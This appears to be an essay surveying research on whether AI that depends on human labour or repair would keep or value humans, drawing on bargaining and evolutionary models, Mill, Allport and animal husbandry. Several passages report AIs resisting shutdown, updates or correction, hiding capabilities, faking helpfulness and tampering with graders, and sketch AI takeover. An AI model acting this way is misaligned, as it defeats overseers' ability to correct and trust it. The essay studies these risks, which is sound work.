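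Hendrycks's version would work if developers could build AIs that valued connected wellbeing, and if most people had close ties to such an AI. He predicts that highly capable AIs will come to value it naturally, and cites research in which AIs protected other AI models from being shut down. That is weak evidence that they would protect people. Mostly, though, he presents valuing connected wellbeing as something developers must bring about. He warns that a generic model serving hundreds of millions of users "loses nothing of itself" if it destroys one of them, so he wants AIs to build private histories with particular people. By his account, such an AI would strongly resist any update that erased its distinct memories, which could make it harder for its developers to correct their mistakes.

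## Two models of AI that needs human labour or human repair

Lovelock's cyborgs would need living things to cool the planet, but the AI systems of 2026 need people to make chips, keep power stations running and replace broken servers. People also decide what to use AI for, and Lo and Zhao note that humans still have considerable influence over the deployment, funding and copying of AI systems. People and AI now share research too. For Lo and Zhao's own paper, ChatGPT and Claude derived several of the mathematical results, searched the literature and prepared drafts, while the two researchers supplied the idea and the framework.

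Mohseni thinks two developments could end this dependence. One is AI that can do all the work humans do, and the other is robots that can make and run computers without human help. But the dependence might not end if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

Both papers came out as preprints in November 2026, and neither appears to have passed peer review. Mohseni treats humans and AI as two parties bargaining over resources, while Lo and Zhao treat them as two populations that affect each other's growth. Neither paper estimates how much today's AI depends on people, so the numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

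### A bargain over resources

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials they both want. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Five other quantities matter:

- κ is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its own goal it achieves with each unit of resources.
- θ is its independence, the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human help. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.
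- α is its alignment, the weight it gives to human wellbeing as against its own goal.
- x̄ is the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working, so that the AI can be fully productive.
- x_h is the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI.

Human wellbeing is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans have and s is how productively they can use them. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their wellbeing is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive (s = 10), humans can reach 0.632 with a tenth of the resources, so x_h = 0.1.

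Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about humans at all (α = 0), and that κ = 100, θ = 0.5 and x̄ = 0.05. If the AI took everything and did without humans, it would produce 50. If it left them a fifth of the resources, it would produce 80, and humans would have twice the share they need to match their old lives. Both sides would gain. But at θ = 0.95 the AI would produce 95 by itself and only 90 if it left humans a tenth, so it would rather do without them. If humans also can't hurt the AI, a deal that benefits both sides exists only when

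θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

which here means when θ is below 0.9.

Capability doesn't appear in this condition. With κ = 1,000, the AI would produce 500 alone or 800 with human help, so it would have the same reason to share. An AI could therefore be vastly more capable than humans and still give them a good share of its output, as long as it still needed them. Mohseni assumes it wouldn't, because a more capable AI would also be more independent. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the model.

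Even if some deal would benefit both sides, they may agree on a different one. Each side will accept anything better than what it would get if the talks broke down, and a breakdown may leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Suppose it would halve their wellbeing, to 0.316. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only the twentieth of the resources needed to keep them working. Their wellbeing would then be 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.393, about 62 per cent of what it was before AI, even if the AI depended on them completely. Estonia's landlords likewise gave their serfs very little, although they needed them badly.

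Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 different combinations of settings. A deal that would leave both sides better off existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but an uncaring AI and humans reached one in only 36.8 per cent. This shows that being needed often fails to help humans even when such a deal exists, though the percentages depend on the ranges of settings chosen and so are not probabilities.

Humans might do better by threatening the AI. If they could destroy 20 units of its output, an AI with κ = 100 would lose a fifth of what it makes, and even a fully independent AI would give up nearly a fifth of the resources to avoid that. At κ = 1,000, the same damage would be 2 per cent of its output, and it wouldn't give humans the tenth of the resources they need. Such an AI would also be better off if there were no humans, which gives it a reason to get rid of them or their weapons.

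Humans could instead use their leverage early, by stopping the AI before it became too independent. Both sides might be worse off as a result. The AI could offer humans a generous share of a richer future, but nothing would make it keep its word once it was stronger, so humans might sensibly refuse. In one worked example, humans stopped an uncaring AI in 65 per cent of cases even though another deal would have been better for both sides. With a fairly caring AI (α = 0.8), this rose to 86 per cent, because the AI had already given humans so much that they had more to lose. A very capable AI that expected humans to stop it would also have a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it was aligned.

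### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith's claim in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid jobs is an objection to this. His argument is based on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task while giving up less in other work. In his example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor can produce only $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there would mean losing $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

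The example works because computing is scarce. Smith argues that computing would stay scarce in the relevant sense no matter how much people built, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage would keep θ below 1, because humans would still add something. But they must add more than the share of resources they need. Suppose, to extend Smith's example, that the food, land and energy that support the doctor for an hour could instead run a quarter as much computing. That computing would produce $500 if used for engineering, while the doctor produces $200, so an AI that cared only about output would use the resources for computing instead of supporting her.

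Smith allows this exception. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* about two years later, he added an introduction that called it the real economic danger of AI and suggested laws to limit data centres. He also gave a reason it may not happen soon. By an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips. Without chips to run on, an AI can't turn the resources that feed people into computing.

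This is a good reason to expect human work to keep its value for a while, but a weaker one if there is a superintelligence, which might invent a cheaper way to make chips. Comparative advantage also does not determine wages. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle does not guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

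### Why it matters who else could do the work

Even people whose work an AI needs may gain little from doing it. Suppose an AI needs a town to run its power stations, and two towns could do it equally well. Each had a wellbeing of 5 before AI and would drop to 3 without a deal. The work is worth far more than that to the AI. But if one town asks for a wellbeing of 20, the other can win the contract by asking for 19, and they keep undercutting each other down to 3. Both towns then end up at 3, worse off than before AI.

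The AI in this example depends completely on human labour, but not on either town. Mohseni concludes that suppliers have leverage only if nobody can undercut them, for instance because they bargain as a group. That fits what strikes have done for workers. It also means that Brynjolfsson's indispensable people would have to be indispensable as a group and act as one, which would be hard for eight billion people.

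If several AIs competed for the same human partners, they would bid up the human share to as much as 1 − θ, the whole value of human help. That maximum is a tenth of the resources at θ = 0.9 and approaches zero as θ approaches 1. But the AIs might not compete if they were copies of one model or had the same owner.

People who control something scarce, such as the supply of chips, might do very well. In another worked example, with κ = 100, 5 per cent of humanity controls what the AI needs. Even with no alignment, this group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. To be better off too, everyone else needs an α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. But Mohseni assumed that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Those two assumptions cause this gap, because with the small group's bargaining power and risks, everyone else would need no alignment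 at θ = 0.5.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, humans add nothing to the AI's output, and any resources it leaves them are a loss to its own goal. To leave humans the share x_h, it must give up κx_h of output for the sake of a human wellbeing of 0.632. It will do this only if its concern for humans outweighs the loss, which means that α × 0.632 must be greater than (1 − α) × κx_h. Rearranging gives the least alignment that could be enough:

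α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

With x_h = 0.1 and κ = 100, the AI gives up 10 units of output to provide 0.632 units of wellbeing, so it must give a unit of wellbeing about 16 times as much weight as a unit of output. The table shows how the required weight changes with capability. The middle column is for an AI with all the bargaining power, for which the required weight is somewhat higher. In the last column, AI makes the resources humans hold more productive at the same rate as its own capability grows (s = κ).

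| Capability κ | Least α, with s = 10 | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Least α, with s = κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.61 |

The figure 0.94 depends on the units, so it doesn't mean "94 per cent aligned". If we measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, κ would drop from 100 to 10 and the least α from 0.94 to 0.61, though the AI itself would be the same. In any fixed units, however, α approaches 1 as κ grows and s stays at 10.

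That trend depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, it gains more from each extra unit of resources relative to what humans would gain. This would be true of an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, but not of one that only wanted to prove a single theorem. When Mohseni reran the settings with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, none required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42 per cent before. The alarming figures therefore depend on what a superintelligence would want, which nobody knows.

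Even if a very rich economy could keep everyone comfortable on a small share of its resources, humans would still need some alignment from an AI, as the last column of the table shows. Mohseni agrees that growth reduces the alignment needed, because supporting humans takes a smaller share of resources. But an AI with no concern for humans would gain nothing in return for the output it gave up, even if they needed only a millionth of the world's resources. That share may also stop shrinking at some point, because people need a certain amount of food, land and energy whatever the technology.

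### An AI with no reason to harm anyone

Matthew Barnett argues that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. His argument is strongest if the AI could also get everything else it wanted without taking anything from us, in which case we could go on living as we did before AI.

Mohseni agrees, but doubts that the condition would hold. An AI could make people worse off without attacking them, as farmers did to horses by ploughing up their pasture. It could outbid people for land, energy and materials, and an AI with insatiable goals would always have some use for more.

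*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) mostly discusses AIs about as capable as people. Barnett imagines one that wants only to make paperclips. If it has no legal rights and its owners can shut it down at any moment, it has good reason to deceive them or escape. But if it can own property and make contracts, it can buy paperclips openly, while theft or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, leaving it with fewer paperclips. Barnett thinks that most AIs with goals unlike ours would therefore prefer trading to fighting, and he points out that people with very different aims mostly live together in peace.

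A reader replied that this would stop working as AIs grew stronger. They would lose less by going to war and gain less from keeping humans alive, until the best deal humans could get was a painless death. The reply seems right about a superintelligence, but it doesn't refute Barnett's case for human-level AIs, which would have reason to fear the police. Laws might last longer if humans made them while still strong. But someone would still have to enforce them against the AI later, and if the enforcer was another AI, humans would depend on whether it cared about them.

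People may also want to be able to correct the AI when it goes wrong, and even an AI with modest goals could resist that. In an extension of the model, humans put a weight c on having this control and use it to correct the AI with probability ρ. An AI with all the bargaining power then accepts this control only if α, how much it cares about humans, is at least ρg/(ρg + c), where g is how fully it would achieve its goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more reliably humans would correct the AI, the more it must care about them to accept their control. With c = 0.5 and g = 1, α must be at least 0.17 if humans would correct it one time in ten and 0.64 if they would do so nine times in ten.

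### Cells and their mitochondria

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted. Nearly every complex cell contains mitochondria, which release energy from food and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. The partnership is well over a billion years old, though a cell is far larger and more complicated than its mitochondria. By analogy, an AI might keep humans.

Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls that partner's reproduction. A partnership can end when the need does, as it did in *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondrion had been doing and then lost the mitochondrion.

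*Monocercomonoides* is only one microbe, while nearly all plants, animals and fungi still have mitochondria, so the frequency of the two outcomes supports the objection. Dependence can evidently last an extremely long time when no substitute appears. But an AI could deliberately look for a substitute, whereas *Monocercomonoides* acquired one by evolutionary accident. Humans who survived the way mitochondria have would also be more like livestock than colleagues. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the cell control over the mitochondria, and they can no longer live anywhere else.

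### Helping as insurance

The models so far treat the AI as a single party with fixed aims. But companies copy, change and retire AI systems all the time, and some kinds spread faster than others, which makes care for humans hard to maintain. Suppose caring AIs give a tenth of their resources to humans and uncaring ones give nothing, but monitors catch 30 per cent of the uncaring ones and take half of what they have. The uncaring AIs then lose 15 per cent on average, more than the caring ones give away, so the caring ones spread. If the monitors caught only 10 per cent, the uncaring ones would lose 5 per cent and take over. When the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, Mohseni finds a tipping point, which with these figures comes when a third of the AIs are uncaring, because too few honest monitors then remain.

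Lo and Zhao look for a way in which helpful AIs could win this competition without being policed. Their model of Butler's conjecture has three parts:

1. An AI lineage is a family of copies with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and often the same data centres. The number of copies can be large. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.
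2. In a normal generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, each copy earns resources that pay for more copies. A helpful copy spends a fraction c of them on a service to humans. A self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies.
3. In some generations, with probability p, a failure hits every copy in the lineage at once. It might be a flaw in the weights or a loss of power. Copies then need repair, and humans are more willing to repair the ones that have helped them.

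Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal generations but protects it when there is a failure. For example, suppose each self-directed copy becomes two in a normal generation, helping reduces that number by 10 per cent, and humans rescue every helpful copy after a failure but no others. The table shows the number of copies one would produce over twenty generations, one of which includes a failure.

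| Helpful share of the lineage | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Copies after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×2 | ×0 | 0 |
| 10% | ×1.98 | ×0.1 | about 43,000 |
| 50% | ×1.9 | ×0.5 | about 99,000 |
| 100% | ×1.8 | ×1 | about 71,000 |

The half-helpful lineage does best. A purely self-directed lineage grows fastest while it is lucky, but then dies out. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the best helpful share is p/c, capped at 1, which here is 0.05/0.10, or one half. The helpful AIs become common because their relatives survive, and none of the AIs has to care about humans or know that humans exist.

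### Two ways for the insurance to fail

The model's result depends on humans recognising which AIs have been kind to them and repairing those more readily. If humans repair self-directed copies just as readily, a lineage that would die without humans still gains nothing by being kind to them. A healthier human population could repair more AIs, but that doesn't favour kindness either, because rival lineages that had done nothing for humans would benefit too.

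It depends as well on AIs being bad at repairing themselves. Let t be the chance that humans repair a helpful copy, with 1 − t the chance that they repair a self-directed one, and let R be the lineage's ability to repair itself compared with humans' ability to repair it. The helpful share that does best is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − t)/(2t − 1) − (1 − p)R/(2t − 1)

or zero if this comes out negative. With the same p and c as before, the share is 50 per cent when humans are always right and the AI can't repair itself. It falls to 38 per cent if t is 0.9, and to 26 per cent if humans are perfect but the AI repairs itself a quarter as well as they can. With both of these weaknesses it is only 8 per cent. Helpfulness disappears entirely once t drops to about 0.74, even if the AI has no power of self-repair, or once R reaches about 0.53, even if humans never make a mistake.

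The limits are tighter when failures are rarer. If only one generation in fifty has a failure, humans must be right more than about 86 per cent of the time, and self-repair a fifth as good as human repair is enough to end helpfulness. More reliable AI might therefore have less reason to be helpful.

Lo and Zhao also find that an AI lineage may be able to end its need for humans by repairing itself. If resources spent on self-repair protect a lineage more than the same resources spent on helping humans, the lineages that do best stop helping altogether. In the simplest version of the model, they stop all at once. The AI population could also outgrow the supply of human help, except for repairs such as a software patch, which can fix any number of copies.

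Humans might also fail to check which AIs have been helpful. Checking takes effort, and people who don't check benefit from helpful AI as much as people who do. In the model, people who don't check leave more descendants, until nobody checks. This is a strange picture of human institutions, which can change far faster than human genes, and a government could pay for the checking out of taxes. The more immediate worry is that people might reward the wrong AIs. After a failure, a company will presumably first restore the systems that earn it the most money, and these may not be the ones that do people the most good.

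People can influence AIs through deployment decisions as well as repairs. Suppose humans reduce the copying of any AI they judge to be self-directed, helping reduces an AI's copying by 10 per cent, and the judges are wrong a tenth of the time. In one example, a penalty of 10 per cent is too weak, and the self-directed AIs still spread. With a penalty of 30 per cent, the helpful ones win. At 90 per cent, the winners are AIs that accept a small extra loss of copying to look helpful, because even a helpful AI loses most of its copying when the judges get it wrong. Such faking is plausible. Lo and Zhao report that in a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

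### When AI can't repair itself at all

Even where evolution favours some helpfulness in AI, it may favour too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI makes the human population grow, that self-directed AI makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AIs come to outnumber people. If a third of AI activity has to be helpful for humans to survive, a lineage that does best when only a fifth of its activity is helpful will eventually drive them to extinction, provided it can keep growing without them.

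If AIs can't repair themselves at all, a declining human population can repair fewer of them, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. Fewer AIs do less harm, and humans recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under their assumptions such an AI can't drive the human population towards zero, even when it isn't helpful enough to keep that population growing. This is the best result for Butler in either paper, and it doesn't require the AI to be kind or to understand what it would lose.

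The protection is rather grim, though. In the simulation that illustrates it, humans decline until the AI population collapses. Humans then recover, and the AIs grow back once people are numerous again. The human species survives, but many generations live through the declines. The model also lets a population recover however small it gets, whereas a few hundred real people in a ruined world might die out by bad luck.

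An AI with some ability to repair itself escapes this trap, and the outcome then depends heavily on chance. Lo and Zhao ran one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only when the failures happened. In 52 per cent of the runs, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In two runs they describe in detail, humans flourished in the one with five failures in the first generation and headed for extinction in the one with a single failure.

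## When people come to value what they once only used

The helpful AIs in Lo and Zhao's model need not care about the humans who repair them. But people sometimes come to care about what they first kept for its use. A farmer who got a dog to guard the yard may sit up all night with it ten years later, when it is deaf, lame and no good as a guard. If long reliance regularly had this effect, the argument from dependence would have the premise it lacks, because a being that relied on us would eventually come to value us.

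### Mill on money and virtue

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), explained how a means can become an end. He thought money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. But people use money so often to get other things that they come to associate it with satisfaction, and some end up wanting it for itself. He observed that the desire to possess money can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. An old miser, for example, may refuse to part with his money even though he no longer wants anything it can buy.

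This suggests that we can test whether someone values a thing for its own sake by seeing whether they still value it once it is no longer useful to them. A miser still loves money he has no use for. A commuter who sells her car once a train line opens evidently didn't love it, or didn't love it enough to keep it.

Mill's other example was virtue. People may start being honest because it benefits them, and come to want honesty "not as a means to happiness, but as a part of their happiness". He added that the love of money, power or fame can make someone harmful to others, whereas the love of virtue makes him a blessing to them. Coins gain nothing from a miser's love, and he may starve his servants to save a few more. A trader who has come to love honesty will keep dealing fairly with customers he no longer needs, even if he isn't fond of them.

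Mill was defending the view that people want only happiness for its own sake. Moore, in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, thought these examples contradicted that view, and asked whether actual coins could be part of anyone's pleasure. He seems right. But Moore did not dispute that people can want things other than pleasure for their own sake, and the argument from dependence would need only that claim.

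### Allport's functional autonomy

In the 1930s many psychologists traced every adult motive to a few instincts. The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, objected that motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do shoddy work, even when it would pay better. A student picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays with the subject for life.

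His most relevant example is a mother who never wanted her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours or the law, or hopes he will support her in old age. Through looking after him, she comes to love him. Even if he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, she sticks by him, so her love outlasts any usefulness he might have had. It also differs from the miser's, because she wants her son to fare well.

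The experiments Allport cited are less impressive. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept performing it when full. Other rats were still cleaning their ears a month after researchers had put an irritant on them, though no irritation remained. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up the pace after their employers withdrew it. These may only be habits, which can persist without the rats or workers coming to value anything new.

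The psychologist William McDougall, who thought that only instincts could drive behaviour, raised a good objection. If practice can turn a habit into a motive, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, yet hardly anyone gets dressed because they enjoy it. Allport replied that only unfinished skills drive people. A child learning to walk does it for fun, while an adult walks to get somewhere. He thought art, science and love keep motivating people because nobody ever perfects them.

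If he was right, people are unlikely to grow fond of a supplier that never fails. City residents, for example, depend completely on water mains but rarely think about them until they burst.

### Paying students to read Marcus Aurelius

Later psychologists have tried to work out when a means becomes an end. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) think this happens when people stop separating an activity from the goal it serves, which they call means-ends fusion. They expect more fusion when the activity and the goal often occur together, are linked only to each other, or are similar, and when the goal follows quickly. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley give the example of gambling, where the wish for money merges with the excitement of pulling the lever.

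The second condition is the closest to dependence. People are more likely to come to enjoy an activity for itself if it is the only one that achieves a goal. Having no substitute might therefore help a thing come to be valued for itself, as well as protecting it while the need lasts. But having many uses might make this less likely. Fishbach and Woolley describe a study in which young children ate less of a snack, such as crackers, after hearing that it would also help them to read or count.

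Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether people still value something once it is no longer useful to them. They asked 58 students at a Chinese university to read extracts from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, and promised each a bonus of 5 yuan on top of a basic payment. Half would get the bonus straight after the first session, and the other half three days later, after a second session. At the second session, the first group had already received their bonus and knew there was no more money to come, while the others were about to get theirs. Both groups read another extract and rated how much they enjoyed it and wanted to continue.

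Students who had already received the bonus were keener than those still waiting for it, averaging 5.18 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.54). If the bonus had only made the reading worth putting up with, the students still waiting should have been keener. The result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and the 95 per cent range for the difference runs from 0.01 to 1.53, so the real effect could be tiny. Three days is also a short time to go without a reward, and Liu and colleagues accept that an easily earned bonus may simply have put people in a good mood.

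Kelley (2018), in *It's about time*, describes earlier experiments in which Woolley and Fishbach also measured what people did. Paying people a bonus for reading immediately instead of later led 35 per cent more of them to keep reading after the reward ended, while paying a larger bonus instead of a smaller one led 19 per cent more to do so. Liu and colleagues also found a clear effect of paying sooner, but no clear effect of raising the bonus from 5 yuan to 7 (p = 0.067). This is a problem for the argument from dependence, because if prompt rewards do most to turn use into liking, people who depend more on something won't necessarily grow much fonder of it.

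Rewards can even weaken a liking that people already have. In a 1973 experiment that Fishbach and Woolley recount, children who enjoyed drawing received an award with a gold star for doing it. Once they no longer expected an award, they drew much less.

These experiments are also about activities, not other beings. They suggest that a dairy farmer might come to love dairy farming, but he could love it and still send every cow to slaughter at the usual age.

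### Hunting partners and friends

Some theories of human evolution deal more directly with care for others. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) propose that early humans reached a point where they had to find food together or starve. Each then had a direct interest in how the others fared, since a half-starved partner would be little help with the next day's hunt. People therefore evolved new skills and motives for working together, they suggest, and avoided those who cheated. When groups later began to compete, people extended these motives from their partners to the whole group.

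An interest in a partner's health is still only a reason to maintain something useful. The interdependence hypothesis uses natural selection to explain how this interest led to care. People who felt real concern for their partners may have kept better partners, and left more children, than people who repeatedly calculated whether a partner was still worth feeding. Once people had such feelings, they could go on caring about a partner who was no longer useful, because the feelings didn't depend on that calculation.

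Experiments with children offer some support. Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2011) let pairs of three-year-olds get toys by pulling ropes together, and arranged for one child to end up with more. That child was more likely to even up the shares if the two had worked together for the toys than if the toys had just been lying there. Chimpanzees in a similar experiment did not share more after working together. So collaboration seems to affect how children treat each other. But sharing a few toys is very different from lasting care, and we can't tell from the experiment why the tendency evolved.

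The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, following Sarah Hrdy, proposes instead that human cooperation began with babies trying to win care and attention from adults. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) tries to combine the two accounts. The difference matters here because babies cannot help with hunting. If Hawkes is right, concern for others may have begun with the people least able to do anything in return.

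In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (1996), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explain friendship by how hard a person is to replace. Banks prefer to lend to people who don't badly need the money. Tooby and Cosmides saw a similar problem for our ancestors, because a hunter with a broken leg needs help most when he is least able to repay it. If his companions only traded favours, they would do best to abandon him, unless nobody else could take his place.

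Suppose that a companion loses 10 units of benefit by nursing the hunter, and that her care gives him a 50 per cent chance of recovery. If he recovers, his company will be worth 100 units to her over the years. If he dies, she can find somebody else whose company is worth 90, so nursing him gains her only 0.5 × (100 − 90) = 5 on average, and she is better off leaving him. If the best replacement is worth only 40, nursing him gains her 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 on average, three times what she loses.

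*Is there something more to friendship than reciprocity?*, from Tooby and Cosmides's Center for Evolutionary Psychology, describes deep friendships as insurance against desperate need. As evidence, it cites the anthropologist Lawrence Sugiyama, who found that foragers often become so ill or injured that others have to feed them for a long time. This shows that the problem was probably real and that people do help each other through it, but not that they are helped because they are hard to replace, since relatives might help anyway. The theory is also difficult to test because, as Ayers and Aktipis (2025) point out in *Beyond transactions*, psychologists have no universally accepted definition of a friend.

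Friendship often lasts after a friend stops being useful. People sit for weeks with dying friends who will never repay them. The theory can explain this if an attachment, once formed, doesn't depend on recalculating the benefits. But it gives much less reason to expect such loyalty to strangers or to anyone who is easy to replace, and most people have only a few close friends.

### Dogs and cattle

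For thousands of years, dogs have hunted, guarded and herded for people, while cattle have pulled ploughs and supplied milk, meat and hides. Most pet dogs in rich countries now do none of this work, yet their owners feed them and pay their vet bills for the rest of the dogs' lives. Farmers rarely keep cattle that are no longer useful. A dairy cow can live for about twenty years, but a farmer usually sends her to slaughter at five or six, when her milk no longer covers the cost of keeping her.

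This comparison isn't quite fair to the farmer, because a cow eats far more than a dog and, unlike an old dog in most Western countries, can be sold for slaughter. Someone may value a cow and still be unable to afford to keep her, like the farmer who was fond of his fourth horse and sold her anyway. It would be fairer to offer him the slaughter price and free grazing for the rest of the cow's life, and see if he cared whether she lived or was slaughtered. An owner can also keep an old animal without caring about it, because he is putting off a decision or hopes it will prove useful again.

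Oxen are a better comparison because, like many dogs, they worked beside the same people for years. Farmers commonly fattened them at the end of their working lives and sold them to the butcher.

India seems to be an exception. Many Hindus refuse to eat cows, and charities run shelters for old ones. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in the 1960s that people had come to protect cattle because they relied on them for ploughing, milk and dung. If so, people learned to revere an animal they had first needed, which would be strong evidence for the missing premise. But other scholars dispute his explanation, and people don't always care for the cattle they revere. India's 2019 livestock census counted about five million stray cattle, many of which farmers had turned loose once they were no longer useful.

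People have not always kept dogs they no longer needed. British cooks once used a small breed called the turnspit, which ran inside a wheel to turn roasting meat. Machines took over the job, and the breed had died out by about 1900. The United States sent roughly 4,000 dogs to the Vietnam War and brought home only about 200. The military had relied on the dogs as much as their handlers had, but it treated most of the survivors as surplus equipment and handed them to the South Vietnamese army or had them put down. Many of the handlers, who had lived with their dogs, wanted to keep them.

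The sociologist Rhoda Wilkie interviewed people who worked with livestock in north-east Scotland. In *Sentient commodities and productive paradoxes* (2005), she reports that their attachment to an animal varied with its role and how long they had known it. Farmers got to know breeding cows as individuals over several years, and some grew fond of them. They stayed more detached from the cattle they were fattening for slaughter, which passed through in groups and didn't stay as long. Hobby farmers were freer to be sentimental and treat their animals as pets.

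Farmers were fonder of their breeding cows than of the animals they fattened, even though a beef farm earns most of its money from the fattened animals. Time spent together explains this difference better than dependence does. Farmers may also avoid becoming attached to an animal they will soon have to send to slaughter, in which case needing its meat would discourage affection.

### Whether the capacity was there already

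Perhaps reliance only brings people close to something they were already capable of caring about, and never creates the care itself. According to Allport, McDougall thought that mothers, kindly philanthropists and even collectors of bric-a-brac all drew on the parental instinct. McDougall could have said that the reluctant mother always had this instinct, and that looking after her child aroused it.

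A good deal of evidence fits this explanation. Children love hamsters that have never been any use to the family, so care can arise without reliance. In parts of the Amazon, people hunt monkeys for meat they need, but they also raise orphaned young ones as pets. They become attached to the monkeys they feed and generally will not eat them. Reliance often fails to produce care. For example, people depend on nitrogen-fixing bacteria without feeling anything for them.

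People with very little sympathy provide some further evidence that dependence can't create care from nothing. Robert Hare's checklist, the one psychologists most often use to diagnose psychopathy, includes both a lack of empathy and a tendency to live off other people. If dependence could create care, some of these people should have come to care by now. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who had would be less likely to get the diagnosis.

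McDougall's explanation fits the miser less well. Nobody is born with an instinct for coins, and a parental instinct seems unlikely to explain his attachment to them. Mill and Allport are probably right that people can learn to want almost anything for its own sake. But when people had no sympathy for the thing to begin with, they usually come to want to own it, as the miser wants to own his coins, or to keep doing something with it, as the sailor wants to be at sea. To come to want another being to fare well, people seem to need some sympathy that reliance can bring out. An AI might have none, unless its training had already given it something similar.

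Habits can still protect others when affection is missing. In Rollin's story, the worker who cured sick pigs in his own time may have loved the pigs or may just have hated to see the job done badly, and the pigs would have recovered either way. But how much a farmer's pride in his work protects an animal depends on what the work is. A cattle farmer who takes pride in his work will feed his bullocks well and call the vet when they are ill, and he will also take pride in how good they look when he sells them for slaughter.

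## Trained AI, and whether a means learned in training can become an end

If relying on another being only brings out sympathy that was already there, an AI seems unlikely to come to care about humans by needing them. But training can change what an AI pursues far more thoroughly than ten years with a guard dog change a farmer, so it matters whether the AI comes to rely on something during training or afterwards.

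In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and each update makes those that led to a reward more likely. Suppose an agent can either fetch a key or wander about, and it fetches the key with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where training adjusts z. At z = 0, it fetches the key half the time. If it then fetches a key, opens a chest with it and earns 1 more unit of reward than expected, a standard update with a step size of 1 raises z by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.62. The update would be the same if the agent had earned that reward for fetching the key itself. After enough updates, the agent may fetch keys even when there is nothing to open, much as Mill's miser wants money when he no longer wants anything it can buy.

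Once training ends, developers usually fix the weights, including z. If an agent then works out that it needs human technicians, it has a reason to keep them, but that discovery doesn't make it care about them. It may even have a reason to avoid coming to care. An AI that wants only to prove theorems would prove fewer if further training made it care about technicians, so it would serve its present goal best by resisting that training. Similarly, a man saving for a house may avoid the animal shelter because he knows he would adopt a dog.

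Butler and Lovelock mostly described finished machines that work out what they need. The hope that need will turn into care is more plausible for an AI still in training. The two cases can overlap, since companies may train new models on records of how people used old ones.

### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can go on pursuing a means it has no use for. The experiment used a game, suggested by Barnett in 2019, in which the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. When the agent touches a key, the key goes into a store shown in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent touches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

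The researchers trained the agent on computer-generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then tested it, without further training, on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, every key opens a chest, so the agent benefits from picking up all the keys it can find. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three keys are useless.

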